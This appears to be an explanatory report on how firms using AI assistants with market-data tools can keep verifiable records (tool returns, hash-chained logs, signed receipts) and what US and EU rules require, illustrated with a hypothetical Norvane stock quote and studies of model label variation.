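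Some data providers sell "point-in-time" databases, which preserve figures as they stood on each past date. Such a database could show that Norvane's annual earnings stood at 2.41 dollars on 4 December, but not whether the model had requested that figure.

The model may also respond differently when given the same input again. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, a study of how summaries affect investment decisions. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts as bearish, neutral or bullish. All the documents came from companies in the S&P 100 index of large US firms. When they gave the model the same documents again, the label changed for 11.0% of the filings and 8.8% of the transcripts. The revised version of the paper reports averages across two models of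 7.0% and 5.7%.

A single rerun would vary more than that, because Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each document before labelling it, which removes some of the random variation. Two individual readings by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite disagreed for 16.3% of the filings and 15.0% of the transcripts.

Klement (2026), in the investment newsletter *Flippin’ heck*, describes the labels as recommendations to buy, hold or sell and attributes the changes to hallucination. But two readings can reach different judgements without either containing a false statement, and the count includes moves to or from neutral as well as complete reversals. The experiment also didn't use a data API. A model copying 48.20 from a short API response should vary much less than one weighing a long filing, so these percentages don't estimate how often a reported price would change.

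Even if a rerun of the model gives 48.20 again after calling the quote tool, this is little evidence that the first 48.20 came from the tool, because the model could have produced it from memory. Rerunning the model on the stored API responses is still useful for estimating how often it misreports such data.

The study also shows why the record should include the text the model read. Many harnesses shorten long tool outputs before passing them to the model. When GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document into a fixed number of bullet points, Gemini labelled the summary differently from the full text for 33.0% of the filings and 23.9% of the transcripts. In the filings, facts that put the headline results in context, such as caveats and comparisons, fell from 25% of the content to 9%. When the researchers added omitted facts of this kind back to summaries that had changed the label, the original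 label returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added background text or random facts.

Suppose the API returns Norvane's earnings with a note that the figure predates a share split, and the harness drops the note to save space before passing the data to the model. An outsider who saw only the full API response would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the note, when the harness is what needs fixing.

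### What standard logs leave out

Most software companies already log what their programs do. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for such logs, includes conventions for naming the parts of a generative AI run, so that different monitoring products can read the same log. A log consists of "spans", each covering one operation from start to end, such as a request to a model or the execution of a tool.

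Under the conventions in late 2025, a tool span recorded the tool's name and could include an identifier for the call. Developers had to switch on recording of the arguments, the result, and the full messages to and from the model. This is a sensible default for monitoring, because the messages can contain private information and take up a lot of space. For Norvane, however, the log would show that `get_quote` ran at 20:15 and how long it took, but not the ticker or the 48.20.

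Switching on the optional fields solves most of this problem. The developer still has to make sure the result includes the time at which the price applied, because the conventions had no separate field for it. Linking numbers in the answer to fields in the returned data also requires extra code.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, such as one in a hundred, to save money. A sample is enough to show that a quote service has become slow, but it doesn't help a client who disputes one answer unless it includes that answer. Monitoring systems also tend to delete logs after weeks or months, while a dispute may arise years later.

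### Hash chains and signed receipts

A complete log is weak evidence if the firm can edit it after a complaint. One remedy uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the record produces a different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record at position *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If the quote is record 2 and someone later changes the 48.20 in it to 41.00, the fingerprint *h*₂ and all later fingerprints no longer match.

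Someone who changes a record can also recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the chain alone offers little protection against the log's owner. The firm therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint regularly with someone it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service. An auditor can then recalculate the chain and compare it with the deposited value. A match shows that nobody has since altered, removed or inserted records up to that point. It does not show that the records were accurate when the harness wrote them, or that the harness recorded every call.

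A signed receipt can answer the question of what the data service sent. The service uses a private key to sign the call *c*, the return *z* and the time *t*:

receipt = Sign(private key, *H*(*c* ‖ *z* ‖ *t*))

Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that call and return. If the firm changed the 48.20 in its copy, verification would fail. Ordinary web encryption protects the quote on its way to the harness but does not provide this proof, because both sides share the key that protects the data, so the firm could have produced a convincing copy itself.

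What a signed receipt proves depends on who signs it. A receipt signed by the data service is evidence against both the firm and the service, because neither can later claim that the service returned different data. A receipt signed by the harness is easier to introduce because the data provider doesn't have to change anything, but it proves only that the harness signed that data. With either kind of receipt, a firm could still fetch three quotes and keep only the most convenient one. Numbering the receipts consecutively would reveal that two were missing.

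The receipt is computed from the call and the returned data, but not from the model's answer. A receipt for a price of 48.20 would therefore still be valid if the model answered 41.00 or gave 48.20 as another company's price. The firm can add the final text the user received to the hash chain, so that later changes to it can be detected, but someone must still compare the answer with the returned data. If the service signed the outdated earnings figure of 4.82 dollars, the receipt would prove only that the service had supplied it.

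A dispute over a wrong price-earnings ratio can involve the data provider, the harness developer, the company behind the model and the firm that sent the answer. With a signed return and an unaltered final text, they can at least agree on which step introduced the error.

### What US regulators ask brokers to keep

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of these firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). In the oversight report, FINRA warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of AI agents that act with little or no human validation. It suggests practices including detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear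 authority to shut an agent down.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, covers logs in more detail. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and responses, which may include "storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". It also mentions tracking which model version a firm used and when, and how to track agents' actions and decisions. The chapter says that inaccurate market data can affect decisions.

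These are points that firms "may want to consider", so they create no new duty. The chapter also doesn't mention the data that tools return. Whether a prompt log would contain Norvane's quote of 48.20 depends on what the firm counts as a prompt. The harness sends the tool's output to the model as part of the next request, so a log of complete requests would include the quote, but a log of only what the user typed would not.

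The SEC's Rule 17a-4 sets binding record-keeping requirements for members of securities exchanges, brokers and dealers (official text in eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). It does not cover a company that offers a stock-information app but is none of these. Most business records must generally be kept for at least three years, according to Saurack (2026) in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*.

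An SEC guide to the rule's amendments describes two permitted methods for keeping electronic records. One is "write once, read many" storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing a record. The other is a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail, including every modification and deletion. A hash chain could help a firm show that such a trail is intact, but the rule does not require one.

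Both methods concern how a firm must keep records that the rule covers, not whether the rule covers a JSON response from a quote service.

### Is a tool's return a record?

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to preserve the communications it receives and sends "relating to its business as such". According to Diamond and Sheridan, the SEC has never clearly defined "communications" or "business as such". Their legal analysis, *AI Prompts and Responses*, sets out the case for and against treating exchanges with a model as records.

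One argument against treating prompts as communications is that a person who prompts a model is operating software, much like searching a database or running a spreadsheet calculation, which firms have not generally had to preserve as communications. The argument on the other side is that a prompt to an outside provider goes to a company whose staff may review it, and the exchange reads like correspondence. Diamond and Sheridan also argue that preserving these exchanges serves the purpose of the rule, because they show how a firm reached a decision.

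The first argument fits a call to a market-data API better than it fits a chat, because one program sends a ticker to another and receives a price, and no person writes or reads a message. But the argument from purpose is stronger for the data the API returns than for most chats, because that data may be the only evidence of where a figure came from. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has resolved the question even for prompts and outputs, as Saurack also notes, so a firm can't assume that the rule does or doesn't require it to keep the returned data.

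The rules are clearer for a final answer that goes to a customer. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications, whether a person or an AI system wrote them, and requires firms to keep those they make available to investors. A broker whose AI assistant told a client that Norvane trades at 20.0 times earnings would have to keep that sentence, but might have no clear duty to keep the figures used to calculate the ratio, 48.20 and 2.41.

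Existing duties of supervision and record-keeping generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, even where there are no specific rules. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports this view from a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers. In February 2026, in a case about text messages, a federal court in Illinois rejected the firm Arete Wealth Management's argument that the phrase "business as such" in the record-keeping rule was too vague to enforce.

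ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. A clearer test might not cover tool returns, because a return must also count as a communication.

Saurack recommends that brokers treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default, and says firms are already moving towards keeping prompts and outputs. A firm that keeps these can also keep tool returns with little extra effort when they are short quotes. Long returns cost more to store, and contracts with data providers may limit how long a firm can keep the data.

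### The narrow reach of the EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

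The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for their life and health insurance. It does not include reporting share prices or company earnings. The logging requirements would therefore not normally apply to an assistant that only answers questions about Norvane, but they would apply if a bank used the same model to decide on personal loans.

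Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not expressly require anyone to keep the data that a tool returned. Article 12 requires logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but it lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A lender could argue that a log of calls and decisions is enough, while an auditor could reply that nobody can trace a wrong decision without the data behind it.

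Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A firm with a listed system needs to check the amended text for the date that applies.

### What finance professionals believe has gone wrong

In September 2026 the software company Macabacus published a survey on AI errors in financial work. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year, while the other 38% were confident that none had.

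The article's headline overstates this result. The survey counted individuals, not firms, and respondents could answer yes even if the error reached only a manager inside the firm. The 62% also includes people who suspected an error but had no particular one in mind, since 46% chose the description "probably, but no one noticed". If the 46% is a share of the 62%, as the article's wording suggests, about a third of all respondents had something more definite to report. If it is a share of all respondents, the figure is 16%.

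Macabacus sells productivity software to finance teams and surveyed its own 75,000 users. The article does not say how many replied. People who had seen mistakes may have been more likely to answer, and the company benefits from concern about unchecked work.

The survey's questions covered financial models and client presentations, where an AI error could be a broken formula, a misleading summary or an invented source. The published results don't separate these errors from figures that a language model misreported after calling a data service, so the survey can't confirm or contradict the benchmarks' error rates.

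The survey is more informative about how firms check such work. Only 23% of respondents' firms had a full set of safeguards, including approved tools, accuracy checks and structured reviews. Among analysts and associates, who often produce the work, 43% said AI had made them more confident in it, compared with 29% of the more senior staff who review it. When asked what would increase their confidence, 27% of respondents chose a full audit trail of what AI had changed. Such a trail would record edits to a document or spreadsheet, so it would help someone check an API figure only if it also included the data the API returned.

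A case from February 2023 shows how outsiders can diagnose a wrong figure when they have the source document. At its launch, Microsoft's Bing chatbot summarised an earnings report from the clothing company Gap, and Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, compared the summary with the report. The chatbot gave 37.4% as Gap's gross margin adjusted for an impairment charge. In the report, 37.4% was the margin before that adjustment, and the adjusted margin was 38.7%. The chatbot also gave an operating margin of 5.9%, where the report had 4.6%.

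Brereton could diagnose the chatbot's errors because the chatbot had read a published document. When a model gets a quote from a market-data API, there is no public copy of what it received. A client could use exchange data to show that a quoted price was wrong, but would need the firm's record to find out why.
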